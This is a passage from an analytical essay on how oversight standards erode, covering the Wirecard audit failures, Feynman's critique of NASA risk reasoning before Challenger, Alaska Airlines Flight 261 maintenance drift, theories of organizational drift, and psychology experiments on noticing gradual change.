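Most of the partners' supposed payments went into accounts that a trustee managed as security against losses. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee to verify funds at Singapore's OCBC Bank. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

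The trustee did not hold the money and could only pass on what a bank supposedly held, so its confirmations were indirect evidence. They would still have looked fairly reliable on the auditors' scale because they came from outside the company.

In late 2019, after accusations in the Financial Times, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, to investigate. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the trustee sent a letter each quarter with a single balance, and Wirecard's accountants entered that total in the books. KPMG found no difference between the books and the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY. The match proved very little, because Wirecard had copied its figures from the trustee.

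The number of letters did not help either. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 5 percent chance the money is missing. If it is, there is an 80 percent chance the trustee is dishonest and will confirm any figure, whereas an honest trustee would refuse. One matching letter lowers the chance that the money is missing to about 4 percent. Eleven more leave it there, because a dishonest trustee would sign them all. If a false reply from the bank would get past the auditor only one time in fifty, a single bank confirmation would have lowered the chance from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

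### What KPMG could not confirm

KPMG asked for account statements or confirmations from the bank itself for 2016 to 2018 and received none. The only evidence for about €1 billion of payments into the trustee's accounts was the trustee's letters. KPMG could verify only €85 million that partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. It concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed.

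By then, even a specialist with six months to investigate had practically no way to verify the earlier balances. Wirecard told KPMG that the trustee had ended the relationship in the last quarter of 2019, just as the investigation was starting, and no longer answered requests. Shareholders could never check the balances themselves, but until then EY could insist on evidence from the bank. According to the NZ Herald, KPMG's Alexander Geschonneck told the parliamentary inquiry that his team's work "was not rocket science" and that EY had not done it.

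The new trustee had supposedly moved the money to two other banks, which were in the Philippines, according to Fortune. The statements KPMG received for these accounts did not mention Wirecard, so even if they were genuine, they were poor evidence of whose money it was. The later bank confirmations did name Wirecard companies, but KPMG had only scans and could not conclude that they were reliable. On 4 March 2020, KPMG's investigators visited one of the banks, where a branch employee told them that the balances belonged to Wirecard. Direct information from an outside source should be near the top of the scale, but three months later Wirecard's board said that the money probably did not exist, according to BTW Media. The scale ranks evidence by how reliable it usually is, and someone committing fraud has reason to imitate the most reliable kind.

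American auditors now have a more specific rule about documents that a company receives from outsiders and passes on to them electronically. They must understand where the information came from and either test whether the company altered it or test the company's controls over it. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). It would not have bound Wirecard's auditors in Germany, but it addresses the weakness shown by the screenshots.

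### The findings and the defense

Rödl & Partner had a month with the files and examined only selected questions. It judged the work only by what EY had documented, acknowledged that other papers might exist, and gave no verdict on the audits as a whole. About 2016, it found that EY had mostly relied on statements from executives who might themselves have been under suspicion. In an addendum on the 2018 audit, the investigators found that EY's data was not detailed enough to check individual transactions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

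In its decision of 31 March 2023, Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each, and banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. Seven other auditors had given up their licenses, which ended the cases against them. The law did not allow the regulator to name anyone, but RTÉ identified the firm as EY from Wirecard's annual reports. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that the decision could be appealed and that the regulator did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently.

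Wirecard defended its accounts until shortly before it collapsed. In *Key aspects of the KPMG report* (2020), published that May, it argued that its revenues for 2016 to 2018 had met the standard for an annual audit, and cited confirmations from its partners and trustees. Wirecard was appealing to a lower standard of proof than KPMG's, and KPMG said that a forensic investigation sometimes demands more than an audit. When EY saw KPMG's draft, it also warned that readers could misinterpret the report without more "context," according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*.

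EY's main defense is that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, as BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator* reports. Good evidence supports part of this. Wirecard's former head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, admitted forging documents in early 2020 that went to KPMG and EY, though he denied any part in the wider fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). EY itself told the financial regulator, BaFin, about false confirmations covering €1.9 billion on 16 and 17 June 2020, according to a BaFin reply published by Fabio De Masi.

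The defense is convincing for the last months, when people were forging documents to satisfy auditors who had started asking harder questions. It is weaker for 2016 to 2018, when EY accepted the trustee's word instead of the bank's. It does not explain the opinion of April 2017, because EY's auditors had already written down which evidence was missing and did not need to detect a forgery.

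## When relaxing a standard is justified

Organizations often loosen their rules because they have learned something, and an auditor who drops a check that has become pointless has done nothing wrong. Designers give a new machine wide margins because they do not know how it will behave, and its operators reduce those margins as they learn. But the engineers who accepted eroded O-rings also believed they were learning how the booster joint behaved. The loosening looks the same in both cases, so the difference between learning and normalization must be the reason for the change.

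### "It has flown safely, so it is safe"

A common reason is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, found that NASA's reviewers often defended a risk by pointing out that the Shuttle had already flown with it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Every flight with this departure from the standard has landed safely.
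2. The next flight will be like those flights.
3. If the departure were dangerous, it would have destroyed a vehicle by now.
4. Any danger that the record cannot exclude is small enough to accept.
5. So it is safe to fly again.

Every flight with eroded O-rings before Challenger landed safely, but a list of safe landings leaves out most of what the engineers knew. Feynman argued that if the chance of a loss was not tiny, near failures would appear before an actual one, and the Shuttle had already had some. An official who recorded those flights only as successes was discarding the most important evidence, the near failures.

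The next flight was much less certain to be like the earlier ones. Erosion was worse on some flights and joints than on others, and nobody fully understood why. Feynman asked why the conditions should not one day combine to produce still more erosion. A launch at 26°F had no comparable earlier flights.

### What 24 successes can prove

If each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

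Based on the mission numbers in Gregory and colleagues, the Challenger accident ended a run of 24 successful missions and the Columbia accident ended a run of 87.

| Flights in a row without a loss | Highest loss rate that the record leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 24 (before Challenger) | 11.7%, about 1 in 9 |
| 87 (between the accidents) | 3.4%, about 1 in 30 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| About 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

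The first line means that someone with only the 24 landings to go on could not have ruled out a failure rate of one flight in nine. The actual rate may have been lower, but nobody would knowingly have sent a crew up at those odds.

The figure for 87 flights leaves out the loss of Challenger. Counting all 112 flights before Columbia's last, with their one loss, raises the bound to about 4.2 percent. One reason to restart the count after 1986 is that NASA had redesigned the joint that failed, but the redesign did not address foam. Both calculations assume the same risk on every flight, which is doubtful for a joint that was sensitive to cold.

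Past success can still be good evidence. An airline that has flown a part several million times without a failure has learned a lot about it, as long as it keeps using the part in the same way. The Shuttle had flown too few times for this argument to work.

### The estimates Feynman collected

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

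The 24 successes could hardly settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if the managers were. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had a much larger record of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

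NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. He also found it inconsistent that the officials would not let Ullian estimate reliability from history, yet defended their own confidence by citing the historical success of crewed flight. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA's risk assessments for the Shuttle as a whole were all qualitative, and it used numerical analysis only for particular subsystems. If so, it is hard to see what calculation could have produced 1 in 100,000.

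Engineers also disagreed with one another. For the Shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Two Shuttles were lost in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57. That rate is much closer to the engineers' general estimate than to the managers', although two accidents are too few to measure it precisely.

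### The safety factor of three

NASA had a better argument for flying with damaged seals than its record of successful flights. On 51-C, the cold flight of January 1985, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when technicians cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

Feynman answered by comparing the O-rings to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for extra weight or hidden flaws in the material. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were likewise never meant to erode. The erosion showed that something was happening in the joint that its designers had not foreseen, so nobody could be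 confident that it would stop a third of the way through next time.

Thiokol calculated its limit on erosion with a mathematical model, and Feynman wrote that the worst mistake was believing the answer. Analysts calculated the heat of the gas jet hitting the ring and assumed that erosion rose in proportion to that heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent they got by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others half, so erosion of twice the predicted depth was quite possible even if the rest of the model was right. The strength of the jet also depended on unpredictable holes in the putty.

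His reply is convincing for the O-rings but would be too strict as a general rule, because engineers can sometimes tolerate damage that the designers did not intend. A crack in a turbine blade takes time to grow before the blade breaks. Feynman reports that the FAA, which counted any such crack as a failure, was considering rules that would give credit for this time, but only after careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. He did not object to this, but he did object that NASA had given itself the same credit for the Shuttle's main engines when none of these conditions applied.

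### How NASA relaxed the rule for turbine blades

NASA seems to have begun with the FAA's practice. To certify an engine for a given running time, two sample engines each had to run for twice that time without failing. Feynman traced how the rule weakened for the blades in one of the engine's fuel pumps:

1. NASA applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines, because technicians replaced major parts so often.
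2. Tests found cracks in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit.
3. NASA stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that had broken completely.

Blades had already cracked at the new limit of 1,900 seconds, and the old rule would have required a wide margin below that time. NASA defended the limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds, twice the limit, without a crack. But two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Later experiments found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

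By the final definition, no engine had ever failed. NASA reasoned that cracks grow slowly, so technicians who inspected the blades between flights could replace any cracked ones in time. This made the cracks a maintenance problem, and later managers treated foam in much the same way. Feynman conceded that NASA might be right, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and no blade had broken off. He doubted only that three engines were enough to show that a crack could never grow to a break within one mission.

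### A test for relaxations

These cases suggest judging a relaxation by whether it rested on new evidence about how the part fails, how quickly and under what conditions, or only on the absence of disaster.

The decision to keep flying after the foam loss on STS-112 fails easily, because NASA made it before anyone had explained the loss.

The O-rings are harder to classify. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, reports that senior managers and engineers judged the joints safe after "improvements, reviews, and many successful tests." In 1984, Thiokol also had its calculated limit and its experiment on a cut ring. The people who accepted the erosion would have sincerely said that they had new evidence about the mechanism.

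The test therefore needs the FAA's conditions as well. The model of the erosion was a fitted curve with wide scatter, and the experiment on a cut ring did not establish how deep the next jet of gas would cut. A real understanding of a mechanism also yields testable predictions, and people who relax a standard because of that understanding should restore the standard when a prediction fails. By that rule, NASA should have stopped accepting erosion in June 1985, when technicians opened the nozzle joint and found the ring far more eroded than the analysis allowed.

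Evidence of what people knew when they relaxed a standard is a better check on the test than whether the relaxation "proved right." Judging by outcomes can easily bring back the inference from past success. If a council halves its inspections of a bridge and the bridge stands for ten more years, the council may have been lucky.

NASA's return to flight after Challenger is an example, although NASA was lifting a grounding, not loosening a written limit. By the end of 2002, the redesigned joint and the shedding foam had the same record of 87 flights without a loss, so the record alone gave no reason to trust one more than the other. But investigators had worked out how the old joint failed, and NASA had changed it, whereas nobody had established why the foam came off.

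Suppose a town council has a written rule that the welds on its footbridge must be tested every year, and it wants to test them every two years instead. Laboratory tests on the same steel under the same loads show that a crack takes at least eight years to grow from a size that ultrasound can detect to a dangerous one, so technicians would still get four chances to find it. If each test finds nine cracks in ten, and a miss in one test does not make a miss in the next more likely, only one crack in 10,000 would escape all four. The council has good grounds for the change, as long as it returns to yearly tests if a crack grows faster than the laboratory predicted.

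If the inspector's only reason for the same rule were that he had found no cracks in ten years, the council would have almost no grounds for adopting it. Even if his tests were perfect, ten clean years would exclude only a yearly chance of a crack above about 26 percent.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Alaska Airlines Flight 261 is a harder case, because regulators approved the relaxations and nobody considered them risky. The plane, an MD-80 airliner, crashed into the Pacific off California in 2000 after the mechanism that adjusted its tail broke. In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Dekker traces the accident back to the 1960s. A nut moved up and down a long screw, the jackscrew, to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. The threads carried about 5,000 pounds and wore away without grease.

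| Date | Interval between greasings, in flight hours |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s, the manufacturer's recommendation | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 (a limit of eight months) |

After 1985, no single step lengthened the greasing interval by more than 60 percent. Three of the steps, in 1987, 1991 and 1994, happened because the routine check that included the greasing became less frequent. On Dekker's account, then, the interval could grow without anyone deciding that this screw needed greasing less often.

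Mechanics also measured the play between the screw and the nut, which showed directly how far the threads had worn. The manufacturer had introduced this check because the threads were wearing faster than it had predicted. Between 1985 and 1996, the airline extended the interval between checks from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. The manufacturer recommended 3,600 hours, so the airline could have justified relaxing the original interval somewhat, but it went to 5,000 in one step.

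The extensions appear to fail the test. The committees that wrote the maintenance rules were working from "incomplete, emerging information," in Dekker's words, and the absence of trouble made each extension look safe. Worse, the airline was both greasing the screw and checking it for wear less often. Longer intervals also made any mistake more serious. Investigators found no evidence that mechanics had greased the screw adequately at the last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Under the original schedule, one missed greasing would have left it without fresh grease for 600 to 700 hours.

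### Rival theories of drift

Researchers have several names for this kind of slide, and they disagree about its causes and whether it can ever be benign. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) are the most pessimistic. In *Challenger*, they argue that success changes people's beliefs about the chance of future success, while engineers and managers with partly conflicting goals keep adjusting the system. They call this "fine-tuning" and claim that it lowers the odds of success and continues until something serious fails. This fits the O-rings well, but as a general law it does not easily account for the council that tests its welds every two years and watches for fast-growing cracks.

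Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø laboratory, put more weight on outside pressure. His 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes people at work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, excessive workload, and loss of control of the hazard. Management pushes them away from bankruptcy and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from excessive workload, so they tend to migrate toward loss of control. In a system with several layers of protection, breaching one has no visible effect, and each person's safety depends on whether others elsewhere have breached theirs. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, which shows that his account is coherent but not that real organizations behave this way.

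Despite this, Rasmussen thought that operating close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than demanding a large margin, because people under pressure use up wide margins in unpredictable ways. His argument supports relaxing some standards, and it matches the footbridge case, where the inspector knows how long a crack takes to become dangerous.

In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a U.S. Army officer, explains the accident partly by "practical drift," in which practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, adds that behavior becomes looser when procedures are too strict. If he is right, keeping an unrealistic rule also does harm, because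 it teaches people that they can ignore rules. Changing such a rule openly may be safer than leaving it in place.

The article *Barry Turner* explains that Turner, who studied inquiries into British disasters, thought a disaster begins in a normal-seeming period when people share accepted beliefs about hazards. During an "incubation period," events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing. His theory best fits the worn threads that nobody was tracking. It fits the O-rings less well, because engineers noticed the damage every time and wrote memos about it.

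Dekker calls the process "drift into failure" and emphasizes how ordinary it is. People doing normal work can easily measure what they save by a small change, but not how much safety they have given up. Each safe result then becomes the starting point for the next small step. Someone who applied the five theories to the airline and the footbridge would reach different verdicts:

| Theory | Alaska's approved greasing intervals | Weld tests every two years, based on crack growth |
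|---|---|---|
| Starbuck and Milliken | Fine-tuning that lowered the odds of success | The same |
| Rasmussen | Migration toward a boundary that nobody could see | Acceptable, because the boundary is known |
| Snook | No drift in the interval itself, because the written rule changed too; drift if mechanics skipped a greasing | No drift |
| Turner | Incubation, to the extent that nobody took in the wear | No incubation unless people overlook surprising cracks |
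| Dekker | Drift into failure | Adaptation, which could turn into drift |

Snook's concept is the least useful for approved relaxations such as waivers, because an organization can close the gap between rule and practice by rewriting the rule. Starbuck and Milliken's approach would detect more of the dangerous cases but would also condemn good changes. The test of whether a relaxation rests on a known mechanism or only on the absence of disaster is closest to Rasmussen's view, because people can see a boundary largely by knowing the mechanism.

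Dekker raises the most serious objection to any such test. He argues that committees keep revising standards as operating data arrive, so people have no fixed mark to depart from. Before 1985, someone at Alaska Airlines might have reported a missed 2,500-hour wear check as an incident, but by 1996 the longer interval was the rule. Learning also involves revising rules as data arrive, so someone inside the process may not be able to tell it from erosion. At Alaska, wear measurements would have shown the difference, but technicians did not have to record them, and the manufacturer had expressed no interest in seeing them.

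## Experiments on noticing gradual change

At Alaska Airlines, nobody had a series of wear measurements that could have shown a trend. Psychologists have studied an easier case, in which one person sees every step of a change. Unlike accident investigators, they can bring one group to an end point slowly and another to the same point suddenly, then count how many people in each group object.

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported the best-known experiments of this kind and concluded that people checking someone else's work let a gradual decline pass more often than a sudden one. Bazerman no longer stands by that conclusion because an attempt to repeat one of the experiments failed. The design still shows how hard it is to tell whether people approved the work because they missed the decline or for some other reason.

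### The penny-jar experiments

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman began by imagining an accountant who audits a large company. In one version, the company keeps honest accounts for three years and breaks the law in the fourth. In the other, it keeps honest accounts for one year and then stretches the rules a little further each year, until its fourth-year accounts are just as bad. Gino and Bazerman expected the accountant to be more likely to approve the accounts in the second version, partly because of the "induction mechanism" proposed by Tenbrunsel and Messick. People judge new actions against past ones, so whatever closely resembles last year's acceptable behavior seems acceptable too. NASA's reviewers had judged new O-ring damage against earlier damage in much the same way.

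In Study 1, 76 people, most of them students, looked at pictures of a jar of pennies on a computer screen. After some practice and 16 rounds of guessing the amounts themselves, they became "approvers." In each round, they saw a picture of the jar with an estimate below it and could either reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

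The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups then saw identical estimates until the sixteenth round, so any difference in their answers had to come from the earlier estimates.

Approvers earned 4 percent of every estimate they signed for and nothing when they refused. One time in ten, the computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if it was outside the limit. Gino and Bazerman wanted to imitate an auditor's position, with a financial reason to please the client but a risk of being penalized for approving too much. The incentive to sign dishonestly was small, though. Signing for $14 earned 56 cents and a false signature cost 50 cents in fines on average, so an approver who was certain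 the jar held $10 could expect to gain about six cents by signing.

The next three experiments changed the approvers' task or their pay. The approval rates below cover only the rounds in which both groups saw the $14 estimates.

| Experiment | People | Basis of approvers' pay | Approval after a gradual rise | Approval after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, with occasional fines | 52% | 24% |
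| Study 2 | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| Study 3, first half | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| Study 3, second half | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

Study 2 tested whether the approvers believed what they were signing. After two rounds at $14, participants estimated the jar's contents themselves and earned money only if they came within 10 percent. The gradual group's average guess was $11.14 and the sudden group's was $10.23. On these figures, the slow rise had distorted people's view of the jar, but not nearly enough for them to honestly certify $14.

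In Study 3, Gino and Bazerman looked for signs that the gradual group was unaware of the problem. That group decided faster, taking 5.6 seconds on average compared with 7.4 for the sudden group. Participants also completed twelve word fragments, such as FR followed by three blanks, which could become "fraud" or "fruit." The gradual group wrote an average of 0.96 words related to unethical behavior, and the sudden group wrote 1.34. These results are weak evidence about what people were aware of, because the sudden group had just seen a strange jump in the estimates, which would make people slow down and think about cheating.

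A more basic problem with the design is that the two groups had different training in what $10 in pennies looks like. By the eleventh round, the sudden group had seen ten correctly labeled pictures of a $10 jar. The gradual group had seen one correct label followed by nine increasingly wrong ones, and nobody told them the labels were wrong. An approver who trusted the earlier labels could sign for $14 by mistake, even if they were no worse at noticing gradual change than sudden change. Overseers face a similar danger, because they may learn what "normal" looks like from the organization they oversee. But showing approvers one correctly labeled jar would prevent this mistake, and it would not matter whether the false labels had risen slowly.

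The round-by-round figures are also odd. In Study 1, 26 percent of the gradual group approved an estimate of $14.02 in the eleventh round, and 61 percent approved $14.01 in the twelfth. Approval jumped similarly in Studies 2 and 3. Gino and Bazerman suggested that approvers might have been rewarding small transgressions or becoming less sensitive to repeated ones. Neither explanation accounts for why people who had supposedly grown used to a slow rise would resist its last step and then accept nearly the same figure one round later.

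### The failed replication

In February 2025, Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino record where the data for their joint papers came from. He had taken part in a direct replication of what he called "a representative study" from the paper, repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims.

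The same page's entry for each of the four experiments records that Gino was involved in collecting the data, that her co-author never had the raw data, and that he lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results.

Unless the new study was much smaller than the original, its failure to replicate is good evidence that the real effect is weaker than Gino and Bazerman reported, and it may be zero. If the true effect were as large as the one in Study 1, a replication with the same number of people would detect it about 96 times in 100. However, one failed replication does not prove that an effect is absent, and Bazerman does not say which experiment his group repeated, how many people took part or how large a difference they found.

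Without the data, nobody can check the published figures. The claim that overseers are more likely to overlook gradual misconduct than sudden misconduct is therefore still a reasonable guess, with about as much support as it had before 2009.

A second paper by the same pair, written with Lisa Shu in 2010, is also in doubt. One of its experiments concerned outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, which would make the decision to launch look wiser after every safe landing. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* used an analysis plan set in advance, and its main test did not reproduce the finding. On Many Co-Authors, Bazerman has withdrawn his support for the 2010 paper too. Outcome bias in general does not depend on this one experiment about ethical judgments, but the paper is no longer a good reason to believe in it.

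Some research on "slippery slopes" examines how a person's own misconduct grows, not whether other people notice. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues, who found that getting away with minor infractions makes it easier for people to justify serious ones. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* also defines the moral slippery slope in terms of a person's own behavior. The effect might apply to a bridge inspector who skips a few welds one year and more the next, if he knows that he is cutting corners. The experiments don't show whether the council reading his letters would notice. The effect would not apply to the inspector if he sincerely believed the skipped tests were unnecessary, as NASA's managers seem to have believed about much of what they waived.

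### Judging whether something has changed

Experiments on judging uncertain signals have fared better. *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) built on work Cade Massey and George Wu published in 2005. Participants tried to work out whether a hidden process had switched from one state to another.

A computer drew balls from one of two bins, one mostly red and one mostly blue. It started with the red bin, and before each of ten draws there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to the blue one. After seeing each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colors in each bin. The main color made up 60 percent of each bin in the noisiest version and 90 percent in the most precise, where a single blue ball was strong evidence of a switch.

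The task has a correct answer. Let *q* be the chance of a switch before each draw, and let *d* be how many times more likely a blue ball is from the blue bin than from the red one. After two blue balls in a row, the odds that the computer has switched are

[*q* × *d*² + (1 − *q*) × *q* × *d*] ÷ (1 − *q*)².

The first term covers a switch before the first draw, the second covers a switch between the two draws, and the bottom line covers no switch. The same two blue balls should lead to very different conclusions, depending on the setting:

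| Chance of a switch before each draw | Bins with 60% of the main color (*d* = 1.5) | Bins with 90% of the main color (*d* = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 20% | 52% | 96% |

(Li and colleagues print 92 percent for the last case, but their own formula gives that answer for a 10 percent chance of a switch.)

Someone who answered "60 percent" every time would be far too alarmed in the top left corner and far too calm in the bottom right. People make a similar but milder mistake, which Massey and Wu called "system neglect." They react mainly to the signals and give too little weight to the system that produces them.

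Li and colleagues tested 240 people at the University of Chicago. Each completed twenty trials with one of twelve combinations of *q* and *d*, learning the truth after each trial. They overreacted most when switches were rare and signals noisy, and underreacted most when switches were common and signals precise. Of 48 comparisons between pairs of settings, 41 went in the predicted direction.

Practice helped only a little. Participants earned money for accuracy, and their earnings rose from 84 percent of what a perfect calculator would have made in the first four trials to 87 percent in the last four. In those last four trials, 39 of the 48 comparisons still went in the predicted direction. Overseers seldom get feedback as quick or clear as these participants did.

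These results do not show that people are generally slow to notice change. Many of the hazards that overseers watch for are rare and have unreliable early signs. In such settings, Li and colleagues found that people tend to see changes that have not happened. An overseer who behaved like their participants would raise too many false alarms, the opposite of what happened at NASA.

System neglect is more relevant to the erosion of assurance than to the decline in hardware standards. The wording of the letters about the footbridge stayed the same while the inspections behind them became almost useless. Someone who reacts to the wording and gives too little weight to the method behind it will find the tenth letter about as reassuring as the first. In their 2005 experiments, Massey and Wu changed the precision of the signals after every trial, and participants still adjusted too little. The council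 had a harder task because nobody told it that the method had changed.

Li and colleagues connect system neglect with an earlier distinction by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky between the strength of evidence and its weight. An enthusiastic letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but the weight it deserves depends on the writer's credibility. In these terms, the trustee's letters to Wirecard's auditors, which matched the company's books exactly, were strong evidence that deserved little weight.

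The experiment differs from the council's situation in two ways. First, its main results concern reactions to blue balls, which were signs of trouble, whereas the council received only reassuring letters. Li and colleagues note that reactions to red balls, the reassuring signals, follow a different pattern. Second, the computer switched bins all at once, whereas the inspections declined gradually. However, Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), who found system neglect when the process and its signals changed continuously.

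### Shifting categories and near misses

People can also change what they count as a problem. In 2018, the psychologists David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and their colleagues showed people a long series of dots in shades from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. As the experimenters made blue dots rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue, even when they were warned about this and paid to stay consistent. People widened their categories in the same way when judging whether faces looked threatening or whether research proposals were unethical.

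If people broaden a category as examples of it become rarer, a regulator who sees fewer serious violations would start objecting to minor ones, which would be a kind of vigilance. Normalization of deviance requires the reverse, in which people who see many bad cases narrow their idea of what counts as bad. If categories shrink as readily as they grow, that would help explain why a scorched O-ring no longer seemed like an emergency by 1985. But NASA's engineers also had calculations and tests that persuaded them the damage was tolerable, so a shift in perception is at most part of the explanation.

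In their 2008 paper *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to evaluate the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, escaped disaster by luck (a near miss), or failed. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who had information about near misses were more willing to take a risky option.

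Feynman complained that NASA's reviewers treated safe landings this way, and Jerry Smelser's argument for flying after STS-112 has the same flaw. The participants in these experiments had less excuse, because the description they read made luck's role fairly plain. They seem to have known about the danger and discounted it because nothing bad had happened.

### What carries over to institutions

People looking at pictures or balls on a screen are in some ways worse placed than a regulator to notice gradual change. They work alone and have seconds to decide, and Gino and Bazerman's approvers could not go back to compare the first picture with the last. NASA kept records, and its engineers at Marshall wrote memos about the joint for years. An organization can notice a change that all of its members miss individually if someone compares the old file with the new one.

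In other ways, gradual change is easier to notice in the laboratory. The same person sees the whole series, whereas the official who read the first report on a problem may have left before the tenth arrives. Participants in the ball experiments knew that a switch was possible and that they were supposed to detect it. Moore, who chaired the final readiness review for Challenger, had many other things to decide and was not looking for a change in how well others had examined one joint.

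The experiments also test perception and judgment, but some of the failures in the accident record happened later, when people had to act. EY's auditors knew which evidence from Wirecard was missing, and Thiokol's engineers had measured the O-ring erosion, so better perception would have changed little in either case.

A change can go unnoticed even when it happens quickly, as Robert Lund's experience on the eve of the Challenger launch shows. Gino and Bazerman compared overseers to the frog in the folk tale that stays in a pan of slowly heated water, but apart from their own data, the comparison rests mostly on research in other fields. They cite Daniel Simons's vision research, for example, which found that people often miss gradual changes to a scene in front of them. An official who reads one report a year is in a very different situation, and is more likely to have trouble remembering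 last year's report than seeing this one.

The evidence is better for two other mechanisms: people give too little weight to how informative a signal is, and they treat a lucky escape as a success. This evidence comes from short tasks with low stakes, so it doesn't show how often these errors decide a launch or an audit. It does suggest that a council worried about its footbridge should ask whether the inspection would have found a cracked weld if there had been one.

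## Whether the slide could have been recognized at the time

People who say that an overseer should have seen a slide coming usually mean four things at once:

1. Warning signs existed before the accident.
2. People could have told those signs from ordinary trouble, using only what they knew then.
3. Somebody with the power to act could have put the signs together.
4. Acting on every sign that looked equally serious would not have ruined the organization.

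Accident reports mostly establish that warning signs existed. Readers tend to infer that people could have recognized the signs at the time, but knowing the outcome makes readers poor judges of that. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. This effect, called hindsight bias, is a reason to discount Wiley Bunn's remark that the trend in seal damage "jumps off the page," since he made it after the accident.

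Hindsight can bias which memos are chosen as evidence, even though it cannot have affected the contents of a memo written before the accident. Investigators looked for memos expressing concern about booster joints because a booster joint had failed. NASA's files probably also held memos expressing concern about parts that never failed, but nobody had a reason to publish those.

### Warnings on file

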